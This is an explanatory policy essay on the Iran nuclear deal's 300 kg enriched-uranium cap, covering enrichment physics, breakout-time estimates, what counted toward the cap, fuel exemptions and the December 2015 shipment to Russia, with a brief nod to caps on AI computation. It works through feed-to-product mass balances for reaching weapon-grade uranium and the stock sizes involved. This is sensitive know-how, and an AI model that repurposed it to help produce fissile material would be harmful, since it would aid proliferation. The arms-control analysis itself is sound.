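# Iran's 300 kilogram enriched uranium cap: what counted, what was exempted, and what would count under a cap on AI

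## Why the deal limited stored uranium as well as centrifuges

Iran reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the other participants agreed to lift sanctions in return. One limit capped Iran's enriched uranium, which can be made into reactor fuel or, with more work, a bomb. For 15 years Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 3.67%, "or the equivalent in different chemical forms", according to *Annex I* as published by the European External Action Service.

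The deal is effectively no longer in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The United States left it in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. Before that, officials kept Iran's uranium stock under a fixed limit for more than three years, which required them to decide what counted toward it.

The deal also limited centrifuges. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* summarizes the framework that negotiators settled in Lausanne in April 2015. Under that framework, Iran would go from about 19,000 installed centrifuges to 6,104, and only 5,060 of those would enrich uranium for the first ten years. Even with so few centrifuges running, the deal needed a limit on stored uranium, as some basic physics and arithmetic show.

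### Enrichment

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of one element that differ in their number of neutrons. It is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. Of the two, only uranium-235 has nuclei that split readily enough to sustain a chain reaction on its own. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235.

The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their very slight difference in mass. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, John Holdren (2026) describes how gas centrifuges do this. A rotor spins uranium hexafluoride (UF6) gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall and leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them in cascades,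 where each centrifuge passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. The cascade produces an enriched product and a depleted remainder called tails.

Power reactors typically run on uranium with up to 5% uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer 90% or more. By convention, uranium enriched to less than 20% is called low-enriched (LEU), and uranium at 20% or above is called highly enriched (HEU). The deal limited Iran to 3.67% for 15 years, a level that suits power-reactor fuel and looks far from 90%.

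Uranium enriched to 3.67% is much closer to 90% than it looks. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, and suppose a plant keeps all seven. It must remove about 810 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 3.67%, but only about 180 more to reach 90%. Sébastien Philippe, a nuclear security specialist, makes the same point in WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026), explaining that the early stages take the most work because there is so much more uranium-238 to remove.

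Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units (SWU). Goldston (2026) explains in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* that separative work is the number of centrifuges multiplied by the time they run and by the separating power of each. Holdren calculates that enriching uranium to 5% takes 71% of the work of enriching it to 93%. By the standard formula, reaching the deal's enrichment limit takes about 64% of the work of reaching 90% if the leftover uranium (the tails) contains 0.3% uranium-235 throughout. The share rises to about 73% if the tails stay at the natural level once the plant starts from low-enriched uranium (LEU). A country with enough LEU in store has therefore done around two-thirds of the enrichment work before it breaks any rule.

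### Breakout time and the significant quantity

American negotiators judged proposals by their effect on breakout time, which the White House defined as the time Iran would need to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon. In April 2015 the White House put that time at two to three months and promised that the deal would lengthen it to at least a year and keep it there for at least ten years. The Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* explains that, in Washington's view, a year left enough time to detect a violation and respond with diplomacy or force.

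An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* points out that the deal's text does not explicitly require a one-year breakout time. The deal's physical limits were meant to produce it. According to the Congressional Research Service, breakout time depends on enrichment capacity and on the mass and uranium-235 content of the UF6 fed into the centrifuges. The centrifuge limit restricted enrichment capacity, while the 300 kg cap and the 3.67% ceiling restricted the mass and uranium-235 content of the stored uranium.

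"Enough for one weapon" also needs a figure, and analysts usually borrow it from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". For HEU the amount is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, or 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%. (The glossary sets a separate value of 75 kg of uranium-235 for LEU, which its owner would still have to enrich. Breakout estimates use the 25 kg.)

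The 25 kg figure is a convention the IAEA uses to plan inspections, so that nobody can divert that much material between two visits. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to the common habit of treating it as the least a bomb can contain. A lower value would mean more frequent inspections and a larger budget. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg. Still, a country building its first bomb would probably want a margin, and the Arms Control Association judges in *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) that Iran would likely need at least the IAEA's quantity, since manufacturing wastes some material.

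### How much LEU one bomb takes

The cap allowed 300 kg of UF6, which contains 202.8 kg of uranium. Enriched to 3.67%, that uranium contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity.

The amount of LEU that would suffice follows from a mass balance. Everything that goes into the plant comes out again, either as product or as tails, and the same holds for the uranium-235 taken alone. Write F for the mass of feed and P for the mass of product, and xf, xp and xt for the uranium-235 fractions of feed, product and tails. The two conditions together give

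F / P = (xp − xt) / (xf − xt)

Making 1 kg of weapon-grade uranium, enriched to 90%, takes about 30 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67% if the tails are left at the natural level of 0.71% (0.8929 / 0.0296 ≈ 30). Making 27.8 kg therefore takes about 840 kg of the 3.67% uranium. That is roughly 1,240 kg of UF6, about four times the 300 kg cap.

The calculation assumes that no material is lost in the pipes and that the operators are in a hurry, so they leave the tails at the natural level of uranium-235. With more time, they could strip the tails to 0.3%, which would take more separative work but reduce the requirement to about 740 kg of uranium (1,090 kg of UF6). Some analysts also read the IAEA's 25 kg as the weight of the 90% enriched uranium, though the glossary means the uranium-235 in it. That reading gives about 750 kg of uranium (1,120 kg of UF6). Even a perfect plant that recovered all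 the uranium-235 would need 680 kg of uranium (just over 1,000 kg of UF6). In every case, the permitted stock is less than a third of what one bomb requires.

### What each limit does alone

Even a stock too small for a bomb shortens the time needed to make one, because Iran could enrich its 300 kg first and make up the rest from natural uranium. The same formulas give a rough estimate of how long that would take. The IR-1, the first-generation centrifuge that the deal left running, does between 0.9 and 1.0 SWU a year, according to an American estimate reported by The Washington Institute. The times below assume that every machine works at that rate from the first day. They also assume that the tails, the depleted uranium left over, have the same uranium-235 content as natural uranium when the feed is LEU, and 0.3% when the feed is natural uranium.

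| IR-1 centrifuges enriching | LEU in store at the start (as UF6) | Time to 27.8 kg of uranium at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 | 300 kg | about 11 months |
| 5,060 | 1,240 kg | under 4 months |
| 19,000 | 300 kg | about 3 months |

Only the first row, with both limits in place, comes close to a year. It falls slightly short of the official figure partly because the table assumes ideal cascades. According to *Uranium*, a chapter of a Belfer Center guide to the deal, the official estimate was based on the observed performance of the IR-1 and the layout of the cascades at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. That layout was not suited to producing HEU.

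The second row shows why the deal needed the cap. Iran could have reached that stockpile without installing any more centrifuges. In his Senate testimony *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, David Albright (2015) expected about 5,000 IR-1s to produce roughly 100 kg of LEU a month, weighed as UF6. At that rate, Iran would accumulate 1,240 kg in about a year. A limit on centrifuges alone would therefore have kept the breakout time at around a year initially, but it would have fallen to less than four months a year later. During the talks, Albright (2014) had told senators that a one-year breakout time would require both fewer centrifuges and smaller stocks of uranium.

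Albright's figure also means that Iran would make a third of its allowed stock every month. For as long as the cap lasted, it would have to keep diluting or selling the surplus, or stop enriching. It would therefore have good reason to care whether a given kilogram counted.

The ceiling of 5,060 centrifuges also ran for only ten years, while the stockpile cap ran for fifteen, so the cap would have mattered more in the last five years. *Uranium* expected the cap to slow the fall in breakout time as Iran brought in better centrifuges, but it records disagreement about how far breakout time would fall by year 15, with some estimates of two to three months and others of a few weeks.

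Some experts disputed the official breakout estimate of one year, even for the first decade. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, and Simon Henderson argued in a Washington Institute analysis that the real figure might be seven or eight months. They relied on a remark by the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation that IR-1s yielded "less than 2 SWUs" in practice, and assumed he was measuring in UF6, which would be 1.3 SWU measured in uranium. This evidence is weak, because "less than 2" is an upper bound and the unit is a guess. Richard Nephew, a former US negotiator, replied to this line of argument in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*. He thought 1 SWU a year per machine was reasonable, because it matched eight years of operating experience and because Iran, eager to build up a large stock of LEU, had little motive to run its machines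 below capacity. Heinonen and Henderson had a stronger case for their proposed remedy, a limit on total capacity of 5,000 SWU a year, because a limit on the number of machines depends on a correct assumption about what each machine can do.

Whichever figure is right, breakout time covers only the time Iran would need to produce enough weapon-grade gas for a bomb. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal and build a working device, which would take several months or longer according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. The estimate also covers only declared plants, although American intelligence had thought Iran more likely to use a secret one. Breakout time should therefore not be treated as a forecast of when Iran would have a bomb. These omissions matter less for choosing limits, where it was useful to know how much a given stock of uranium or number of centrifuges would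 change breakout time.

### Who measured the stock and who interpreted the cap

The 15-year cap ran from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken its first steps under the deal, including reducing its stock to 300 kg, and nuclear sanctions were lifted. As Rauf recounts in *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran*, UN Security Council Resolution 2231 of 20 July 2015 endorsed the deal and asked the agency's Director General to verify Iran's nuclear commitments, and the agency's board authorised the work that August. From then on, IAEA inspectors measured the uranium and the agency reported the result.

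Questions about the meaning of the deal's terms went to a different body, the Joint Commission, made up of Iran, the six powers and the European Union. *Annex IV*, also published by the European External Action Service, sets out its procedures. The Commission met at least once a quarter, and an EU representative coordinated it. Among other tasks, it could "provide guidance on other implementation matters", which is broad enough to cover disputes over the stock. Each participant had one vote, and most decisions required consensus, so Iran or the United States could block any interpretation of the cap it disliked. The Commission's work was confidential unless its members decided otherwise, so it could decide to leave material out of the count without the public knowing.

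### Why a total needs a counting rule

A cap on a total needs a counting rule, which sets out what goes into the total and how to measure it. In the spring of 2015, before the cap existed, the political scientist Alan Kuperman complained that the framework would let Iran keep large amounts of enriched uranium in solid form, outside the 300 kg, and turn it back into gas within weeks. Nephew answered in the Brookings commentary that the limit covered solids too. His evidence was indirect. The White House had said that Iran would reduce a stock of about 10,000 kg, and Iran had never owned that much LEU as gas, so the figure must have included oxide. He also admitted that an American fact sheet of 2013 had used "LEU" loosely to mean the gas alone. If Nephew was right, the cap would keep Iran well short of one bomb's worth of LEU, but if Kuperman was right, it might leave several bombs' worth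 in drums of powder. A quota on AI chips or a threshold for training computation also needs a rule for which chips or which computation to count.

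## What the text of July 2015 counted and left out

The final text settled the argument between Kuperman and Nephew. Paragraph 56 of *Annex I*, as the European External Action Service published it, caps Iran's "total enriched uranium stockpile", and the phrase "or the equivalent in different chemical forms" means that oxide powder counts as well as gas.

That phrase determined whether a lot of uranium counted toward the cap. *Update on Iran's Stocks of 3.5 Percent Low Enriched Uranium* (Albright, 2016) estimated that Iran's LEU contained about 8,610 kg of uranium in December 2015, before most of it left the country. About 2,900 kg of this had gone into a plant that turns UF6 into oxide. A limit on gas alone would have missed fourteen times as much uranium as the cap allowed. Kuperman's confusion in the spring was understandable, because descriptions of the Lausanne limit differed. The Arms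 Control Association's *Iran, P5+1 Agree on Framework Deal* had described it as a limit on enriched uranium gas, while a critique from Israel's Reichman University criticized the Lausanne terms for allowing 300 kg without specifying gas or powder.

### How negotiators arrived at 300 kg

Before 2015, diplomats had tried to keep Iran's enriched uranium from being used in a bomb by sending it abroad or converting it into a form that centrifuges cannot use directly.

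Sending the uranium abroad was an old idea. The physicist Frank von Hippel recalled, in Common Dreams' *Iran Reveals Proposal Ensuring Against Nuclear Breakout* (2014), that he and others had once suggested to Javad Zarif, later Iran's foreign minister, that Iran ship its LEU to Russia for reactor fuel instead of stockpiling it. In 2009 Western governments proposed that Iran trade 1,200 kg of its LEU (weighed as UF6), out of about 1,650 kg, for research reactor fuel. A year later Iran had 3,100 kg, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Fuel Negotiations* pointed out that shipping 1,200 kg would now leave enough for a bomb. Washington, which cared about how much would stay in Iran, reportedly raised its demand to 2,000 kg.

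The interim accord of November 2013, the Joint Plan of Action, relied on chemical form instead. Iran agreed to convert newly enriched UF6 to oxide once a conversion line was ready. The line started up only in July 2014 and had made only 151 kg of oxide by May 2015, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *State Department Explanation of Iran's Newly Produced 3.5 Percent Enriched Uranium*. By July 2015 there was a public controversy over Iran's pledge, according to *On-Going Debate Over Iran's Newly Produced LEU Hexafluoride*, by Albright, who heads the institute, and Stricker (2015).

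In October 2013, France wanted Iran's uranium enriched to 3.5% moved out of the country, with the possibility that Iran could recover it later for power plants. Laurent Fabius, then the French foreign minister, lists this among France's aims in Artepolítica's *Inside the Iran Deal*. In June 2014, Zarif offered to convert each new batch to oxide immediately. Common Dreams (2014) reported that the United States rejected any plan that left large amounts of oxide powder in Iran, because Iran could convert it back.

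In September 2014 the negotiators turned to a trade in which Iran could run more centrifuges if it kept less uranium. Albright had calculated that with 10,000 centrifuges operating, cutting the stock to 1,000 kg would give a breakout time of six months, and cutting it to zero nearly a year. Iran's foreign ministry confirmed in October that such proposals were under discussion, but in January 2015 its spokeswoman denied that there was any agreement on a nuclear topic (The Moscow Times, 2015). Three months later the Lausanne framework limited both the stock and the centrifuges.

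None of these accounts identifies who proposed 300 kg or explains why the cap was not 200 or 500. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz credited experts at the US national laboratories with evaluating and developing technical proposals for the American delegation, so breakout calculations probably played a large part. Albright's institute checked the result in April. It estimated a breakout time of at least 12 months, and 15 on average (reproduced in Israel Matzav's *US 'fact sheet' on Iran omits uranium enriched between 3.67% and 20%*, 2015), assuming about 6,000 IR-1 centrifuges, 300 kg of UF6 enriched to 3.5%, and no usable uranium near 20%.

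A cap of 200 or 400 kg would also have been defensible, though. By the formulas behind the table of breakout times above, each additional 100 kg of UF6 shortens breakout by about three and a half weeks, with no threshold at 300. Negotiators most likely chose 300 because it was a round number that kept breakout close enough to a year and left Iran about three months' production to work with.

U.S. officials gave inconsistent figures for the stock they were cutting. Moniz said it would fall by 98%, which implies that Iran started with at least 12,000 kg. The White House put the starting stock at about 10,000 kg, which makes the cut 97%. U.S. officials also disagreed with Tehran about how long the limit would last. According to Third Way's *Iran JCPOA Implementation Timeline*, Iranian leaders claimed after Lausanne that it would last ten years, but the July text sets it at fifteen.

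### From 300 kg of gas to 202.8 kg of uranium

A molecule of UF6 has one uranium atom, with an atomic mass of 238.03, and six fluorine atoms at 19.00 each. The whole molecule comes to 352.02, so uranium makes up 238.03 / 352.02, or 67.62%, of its mass. Three hundred kilograms of UF6 therefore contain about 202.8 kg of uranium, the figure in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019). (The agency used the standard atomic weight of uranium. Enriched uranium is very slightly lighter, but at 3.67% this changes the answer by only about 20 grams.)

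The annex does not define "equivalent". The IAEA took it to mean an equal mass of uranium. This makes sense for a rule about chemical forms, because a chemical reaction changes what the uranium atoms are attached to but not how many there are. Iran therefore could not reduce its count by turning gas into powder, as it could have under a limit on gas alone.

Suppose Iran held 200 kg of UF6, 50 kg of uranium dioxide (UO2) powder and 400 litres of an acid solution with 50 grams of uranium in each litre. Adding up the weights on the scales would be meaningless, since much of the weight is fluorine, oxygen or water. Inspectors would work out the uranium in each and add that:

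| Material | Amount | Uranium content | Uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| UF6 | 200 kg | 67.62% | 135.2 kg |
| UO2 powder | 50 kg | 88.15% | 44.1 kg |
| Solution | 400 litres | 50 g per litre | 20.0 kg |
| Total | | | 199.3 kg |

That equals about 295 kg of UF6, so Iran would be under the cap by 3.5 kg of uranium. The real inventories were similar. On 20 May 2019 the IAEA counted 174.1 kg of uranium: 153.2 kg in UF6, 10.4 kg in oxides and their intermediate products, 4.3 kg in fuel assemblies and rods, and 6.2 kg in liquid and solid scrap.

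Rounding can matter when the stock is large. Albright converted UF6 to uranium at a flat 67%. For the 8,518 kg of UF6 that he thought Iran had before Implementation Day, this gives about 50 kg less uranium than the IAEA's factor, or a quarter of the cap.

### A kilogram at 2% counts as much as one at 3.67%

Paragraph 56 counts the total mass of uranium in the stock, whatever share of it is uranium-235. Iran would therefore reach the cap at 202.8 kg of uranium whether the stock was enriched to 3.67% or to 2%. That amount would contain 7.4 kg of uranium-235 at 3.67% but only 4.1 kg at 2%, and the 2% stock would yield less than half as much weapon-grade uranium if the tails stayed at the natural level.

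The rule also counts uranium only if it is enriched above the natural level of 0.71%, so uranium at 0.8% counts in full and natural uranium does not count. Albright reported that after Implementation Day Iran was running depleted uranium through its centrifuges and enriching it only to the natural level, which kept the machines working without adding to the count.

A cap on uranium-235, or on the separative work stored in the uranium, would have tracked the danger more closely, but every entry would then have depended on an enrichment measurement as well as a weight. The simpler cap on weight errs on the safe side because the 3.67% ceiling limits how much uranium-235 the stock can contain. However, it gave Iran no reason to keep part of its stock at a lower enrichment.

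That reasoning fails for uranium enriched above the ceiling, and Iran had some. The Belfer Center chapter *Uranium* put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to near 20% at about 230 kg, all of it in oxide or already made into fuel. Paragraph 58 separately required Iran to make oxide enriched to between 5% and 20% into fuel plates for the Tehran Research Reactor, sell it abroad, or dilute it to 3.67% or less. Dilution used up a lot of the allowance, because bringing 1 kg of uranium at 19.75% down to 3.67% with natural uranium makes 6.4 kg, all of which counts toward the cap.

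### Getting rid of the surplus

Paragraph 57 gave Iran two ways to shed the surplus that Natanz would keep producing.

Iran could downblend the surplus "to natural uranium level". Diluting it only partway would increase the amount that counts, because the cap applies to mass. If Iran diluted 100 kg of uranium at 3.67% to 2% with natural uranium, about 230 kg would count. Natural uranium alone cannot bring LEU down to the natural level, so the operators have to blend in depleted uranium (tails). With tails at 0.3%, downblending 100 kg of uranium at 3.67% takes about 720 kg of tails. The plant produced the same quantity of tails when it made the LEU, so downblending recreates the original feed and wastes the work of separating it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Reconciling the 300 kg Cap with Iran's Monthly Production* (2015) considered downblending the more reliable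 method. Iran had already diluted some of its near-20% uranium under the interim accord.

The other way was to sell the surplus on the international market and deliver it to the buyer, in return for natural uranium delivered to Iran. A signed contract was not enough. Paragraph 57 does not fix the rate of exchange. Making 1 kg of uranium at 3.67% takes about 8 kg of natural uranium if the tails are at 0.3%, so an even swap by weight would have replaced only about an eighth of the natural uranium Iran had used. The text names one possible customer, a fuel bank that the IAEA was setting up in Kazakhstan. The institute doubted that ordinary buyers would bother with such a small stream of LEU.

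It preferred a third option that the annex leaves open, which was for Iran to stop enriching for a few years, since Iran had no practical need for the uranium. This was correct about fuel supply, but it ignored why Iran had fought to keep its centrifuges running.

Paragraph 57 also sets no deadline, although paragraph 58 allows six months for dealing with certain scrap near 20%. On a strict reading, Iran could never exceed 300 kg, because paragraph 56 obliges it to "maintain" a stock no larger than that. The institute read it this way and wanted a response even if a shipment was several days late. One official from the six powers, speaking to the institute, could not imagine Iran reaching 400 to 500 kg without sanctions returning.

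### Which fuel stayed out of the count

The exclusions are in paragraph 59, and all of them concern reactor fuel. Some exclusion was unavoidable because the core of Iran's Russian-fuelled power reactor at Bushehr holds tens of tonnes of uranium, far more than the 202.8 kg limit. Fuel assemblies that Russia designs, makes and licenses for Russian-supplied reactors therefore do not count towards the limit.

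Fuel from other foreign suppliers is also outside the cap if the supplier and the Iranian authority certify that it meets international standards. This exemption covered the first core of the rebuilt Arak research reactor, which Iran agreed to redesign so that it would produce little plutonium. That core would take about 350 kg of UO2 enriched up to 3.67%, or 308 kg of uranium, one and a half times the cap.

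Uranium in fuel made in Iran counted toward the cap until a Technical Working Group, to be set up by the Joint Commission, found that the fuel and its intermediate products "cannot be readily reconverted into UF6". An assembly made in Isfahan could therefore count while a chemically identical one from abroad did not. The distinction has some basis, because foreign fuel arrives finished, while a domestic fuel plant needs a supply of enriched powder and pellets that Iran could divert before they were made into assemblies. The IAEA's 2019 inventory included 4.3 kg of uranium in fuel assemblies and rods, which shows that manufacture alone did not take uranium out of the count.

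The test depends on chemistry, because centrifuges can enrich uranium only as a gas. To enrich the uranium in a finished fuel assembly, Iran's engineers would have to cut open the metal tubes, dissolve the ceramic pellets in acid, purify the solution and convert the uranium back to UF6 with hydrogen fluoride and fluorine. Paragraph 59 gives two examples of fuel that might pass. One is fuel with impurities such as burnable poisons, neutron absorbers that steady a reactor's output and that an enricher would want to remove. The other is fuel in a chemical form that would be difficult to turn directly into UF6 "without dissolution and purification". The Working Group had a year to develop objective criteria. Iran would also need a plant to do the conversion, and paragraph 58 bars it for 15 years from building or operating facilities that convert fuel plates or scrap back to UF6.

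These obstacles would slow Iran down, but people disagreed about whether they would slow it enough. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026) defends the general principle that fuel assemblies are less of a proliferation risk than UF6, because Iran would first have to turn them back into gas. Albright told senators in August 2015 that Iran could readily convert fresh LEU to UF6, and that making fuel in Iran was therefore incompatible with the cap's purpose. He wanted Congress to rule out every exception but the one for Arak.

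Both can be right, since fuel can be safer than gas and still not safe enough to ignore. The difficulty is the word "readily", because paragraph 59 doesn't specify a number of days or what equipment to assume Iran has. In his 2016 report, Albright argued that the word should be judged by what a government rushing to make a bomb would do, including accepting costs that a commercial fuel plant would not. This is the better standard for a cap meant to lengthen breakout time. Under it, loose powder should almost always count, and even fuel pellets might.

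Albright's fear of a large loophole was less convincing in 2015, because the Joint Commission worked by consensus and the United States could veto any exemption. He told the senators that the United States and some of its allies appeared ready to block every exception other than Arak. His institute went further and described the conditions as "so restrictive as to essentially not allow it". But the veto protected the cap only as long as a government holding it was willing to use it. The Working Group later took up uranium stuck in the pipes of the oxide powder plant, which was not the finished fuel that paragraph 59 was written for.

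### Waste, residue and samples

Paragraphs 56, 57 and 59 contain no rule for waste, contaminated equipment, laboratory samples or hold-up (the material left inside pipes and tanks after processing). Every plant that handles uranium has some of each.

The drafters knew about leftover material. Paragraph 58 covers scrap, but only if it is enriched to between 5% and 20%. Paragraph 25 bans materials including separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, but exempts laboratory standards. Paragraph 45 allows no nuclear material for 15 years at Fordow, the enrichment plant Iran built inside a mountain, yet under paragraph 51 the IAEA will establish a baseline for the "uranium legacy" that will remain there from past enrichment. None of these provisions settles whether the leftovers count towards the 300 kg.

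Read literally, the text counts low-enriched uranium (LEU) in scrap, in waste and still moving through the centrifuges. Paragraph 56 limits the "total" stockpile, and paragraph 59 exempts only certain fuel, which suggests that everything else counts. *Uranium* states that the limit covered scrap and waste containing LEU. A report by the IAEA (2024) includes in-process LEU at the enrichment plants in the paragraph 56 total.

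The argument for leaving some of it out rests on the purpose of the cap. If a fuel pellet can be exempt because Iran could not easily enrich it, the case for exempting a film of uranium inside a pipe, or a trace in a drum of used gloves, is at least as strong. Counting every trace would also require inspectors to measure material that nobody can measure well. But this argument is weaker than it seems, because hold-up (uranium left inside process equipment) can be fairly pure and in quantities worth recovering, and the text required the Working Group's approval even for certified Iranian fuel. With only 202.8 kg allowed in total, 20 kg of residue would take up a tenth of the cap. The Joint Commission adopted its first decision on such leftovers on 6 January 2016, ten days before the cap took effect.

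## The December 2015 shipment to Russia and the heavy water stored in Oman

On 28 December 2015 a ship left Iran for Russia carrying over 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of low-enriched uranium materials. US Secretary of State John Kerry announced its departure the same day in *Secretary of State Kerry's Update on Progress Toward Implementation Day of JCPOA* (2015). In AFP's *Iran ships uranium to Russia under nuclear deal* (2015), a State Department spokesman described a mixed cargo of uranium enriched to 5% and 20%, scrap metal and unfinished fuel plates. He thought the shipment made up almost all of Iran's enriched uranium. Less than three weeks later the IAEA confirmed that Iran was under the cap.

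Iran also had to reduce its stock of heavy water, which certain reactors use. It sent much of the stock to Oman but kept ownership while it looked for buyers.

### The swap

Paragraph 57 let Iran dispose of surplus enriched uranium by selling it abroad in return for natural uranium, as it did in the shipment to Russia. Ambassador Stephen Mull, who coordinated the American side of implementation, told senators on 17 December that commercial contracts with Russia were in place, according to The Iran Primer's *Ambassador Mull on Iran Deal Status*. Kerry credited Kazakhstan with supplying some of the natural uranium and Azerbaijan with helping with the shipment. Norway helped to fund the transactions and manage some of them, though Kerry did not say how much it contributed. The sale needed a third government's money, unlike the open-market trade that paragraph 57 describes, and Albright's institute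 had been right to doubt that ordinary buyers would want Iran's uranium.

Iran seems to have received about as much natural uranium as it had used to make the material it shipped, or more. According to the Iranian news agency ISNA, quoted by AFP, Iran sent 8.5 tons of low-enriched material and received about 140 tons of natural uranium. Totals in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2015) show that the main plant at Natanz had used 11.4 kg of natural UF6 for every kilogram of enriched UF6 it made. At that rate, 8.5 tons had taken about 97 tons of natural uranium to produce. If both of ISNA's figures refer to the same chemical form, Iran received nearly half as much again as it had used, perhaps as compensation for the enrichment work. But ISNA did not give the chemical form. If the 8.5 tons was uranium mass and the 140 tons was UF6 mass, Iran received about 95 tons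 of uranium, almost exactly what it had used.

### How large the stock was

The same confusion of units affects the published figures for Iran's stock before the shipment. AP put it at "close to nine tons", Moniz's promise of a 98% cut implied at least 12,000 kg, and the ship carried 11 tonnes. The IAEA report on the stock in November 2015 shows that all three can be right. Of the uranium Iran had enriched to no more than 5%, 8,306 kg was still UF6. Iran had fed another 4,334 kg of UF6 into its oxide powder plant, which had so far produced powder containing 2,330 kg of uranium.

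| LEU in November 2015 | UF6 mass | Uranium mass | Weight in the form Iran held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still UF6 | 8,306 kg | 5,616 kg | 8,306 kg |
| Fed into the oxide plant | 4,334 kg | 2,924 kg | about 2,640 kg of finished powder |
| Total | 12,640 kg | 8,540 kg | about 10,950 kg |

The first total fits Moniz's statement, since 300 kg is 2.4% of 12,640 kg. The second fits Iran's figure of 8.5 tons and, with the near-20% uranium added, AP's nine tons. Iran's figure is also close to the weight of the gas alone, so it may not have been uranium mass. The third comes to about 24,000 pounds, and the near-20% material and scrap could account for the rest of the cargo. The match is rough because some of the LEU stayed in Iran and some was still inside the oxide plant. The White House's April 2015 figure of 10,000 kg fits none of these totals well and was probably just a round number.

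AP's *US: Precise location of Iran's low-enriched uranium is unknown* reported that Iran had to ship out all but 300 kg of its nine tons. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 300 kg is UF6 mass and the nine tons is uranium mass. Measured in uranium, Iran could keep only 203 kg.

### What the shipment did to breakout time

Kerry said that the shipment "more than triples" the earlier breakout time of two to three months. On 7 January he told reporters that the breakout time had gone "to nine months overnight", according to The Iran Primer's *Progress on Enacting Nuclear Deal*.

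The formulas behind the earlier table of breakout times support only part of this. With the stock cut to 300 kg of UF6, breakout would still take about three months if all 19,000 of Iran's centrifuges were running, and about six months with the 9,156 IR-1s that Natanz was using in the autumn of 2015. It would take nine months only if the number of machines fell to about 6,200, close to what the deal allowed. Iran was removing centrifuges quickly, and Mull had counted more than 5,000 gone by mid-December. Nine months is therefore a fair estimate of Iran's breakout time once most of the surplus machines were out, but it reflects their removal as well as the shipment.

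### The remainder, and custody in Russia

The ship did not take all of the excess, and Mull had told the senators that Iran would dilute the rest to the level of natural uranium or below. Iran had already downblended about 4,118 kg of UF6 enriched up to 2% under the interim accord. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA attributed the reduced stock to downblending or to sale and delivery abroad, but gave no quantity for either. Natanz was not enriching that day and started again a week later. Iran then had to keep reducing its stock, and between March and May the IAEA watched it downblend another 12 kg of uranium, about half of it in scrap.

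When the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Mull on 11 February, Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican, asked where the uranium shipped from Iran was. Mull replied that it was "on a Russian ship, in Russian custody, under Russian control", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congressman Grills U.S. Iran Deal Chief About Location of Enriched Uranium*. He believed it would reach a controlled Russian facility very soon, if it had not already. Fox News' *US says precise location of Iran's enriched uranium unknown* reported that Smith called it "outrageous and unbelievable" to trust Russia with such material. Mull answered that Washington and Moscow had many differences but cooperated closely on protecting nuclear material, AP reported.

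The official in charge could not locate the cargo six weeks after it sailed, which was embarrassing but mattered little for the cap. Russia has nuclear weapons and a large enrichment industry, so Iranian LEU gave it nothing it didn't already have. The danger would have been Russia sending the uranium back to Iran. But Iran had sold it, and a return shipment would have had to go through a government that had signed the deal and could see the IAEA's reports. Smith would have done better to ask what stopped the uranium from returning.

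### Fuel plates that could come back

The participants had already agreed to the return of part of the cargo. Iran had been making fuel plates for the Tehran Research Reactor, which runs on uranium enriched to nearly 20%. Some plates were unfinished, and the deal did not let Iran keep near-20% uranium in unfinished plates. On 24 December 2015, four days before the ship left, the Joint Commission allowed Iran to send them abroad and get them back a little at a time. The decision also covered "mini-plates", small pieces that Iran meant to irradiate in the reactor as targets.

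The procedure worked as follows.

1. Before Implementation Day, Iran sent all the unfinished plates and mini-plates abroad in exchange for natural uranium.
2. Iran could ask for a first lot, containing no more than 5 kg of uranium oxide (U3O8), immediately after Implementation Day.
3. Iran had to make that lot into finished fuel or targets and irradiate them. Any new scrap had to leave the country.
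4. The IAEA checked the work and notified the Joint Commission and the states handling the returns. Only then could Iran receive another lot.

With each return, Iran also repaid a proportionate share of the natural uranium's value, so the arrangement was in effect a sale with a right to buy back.

Five kilograms of U3O8 contains about 4.2 kg of uranium, enough for three of the reactor's standard fuel assemblies. At near-20% enrichment, that uranium contains a little over 0.8 kg of uranium-235, about a thirtieth of the IAEA's significant quantity. The limit on each lot therefore mattered more than the total Iran might eventually get back. That total could have been large, because by November 2015 Iran had put 156 kg of uranium into fuel items for the reactor, but its 39 finished assemblies held only about 51 kg. Some of the difference was scrap, and much of the rest may have been in plates.

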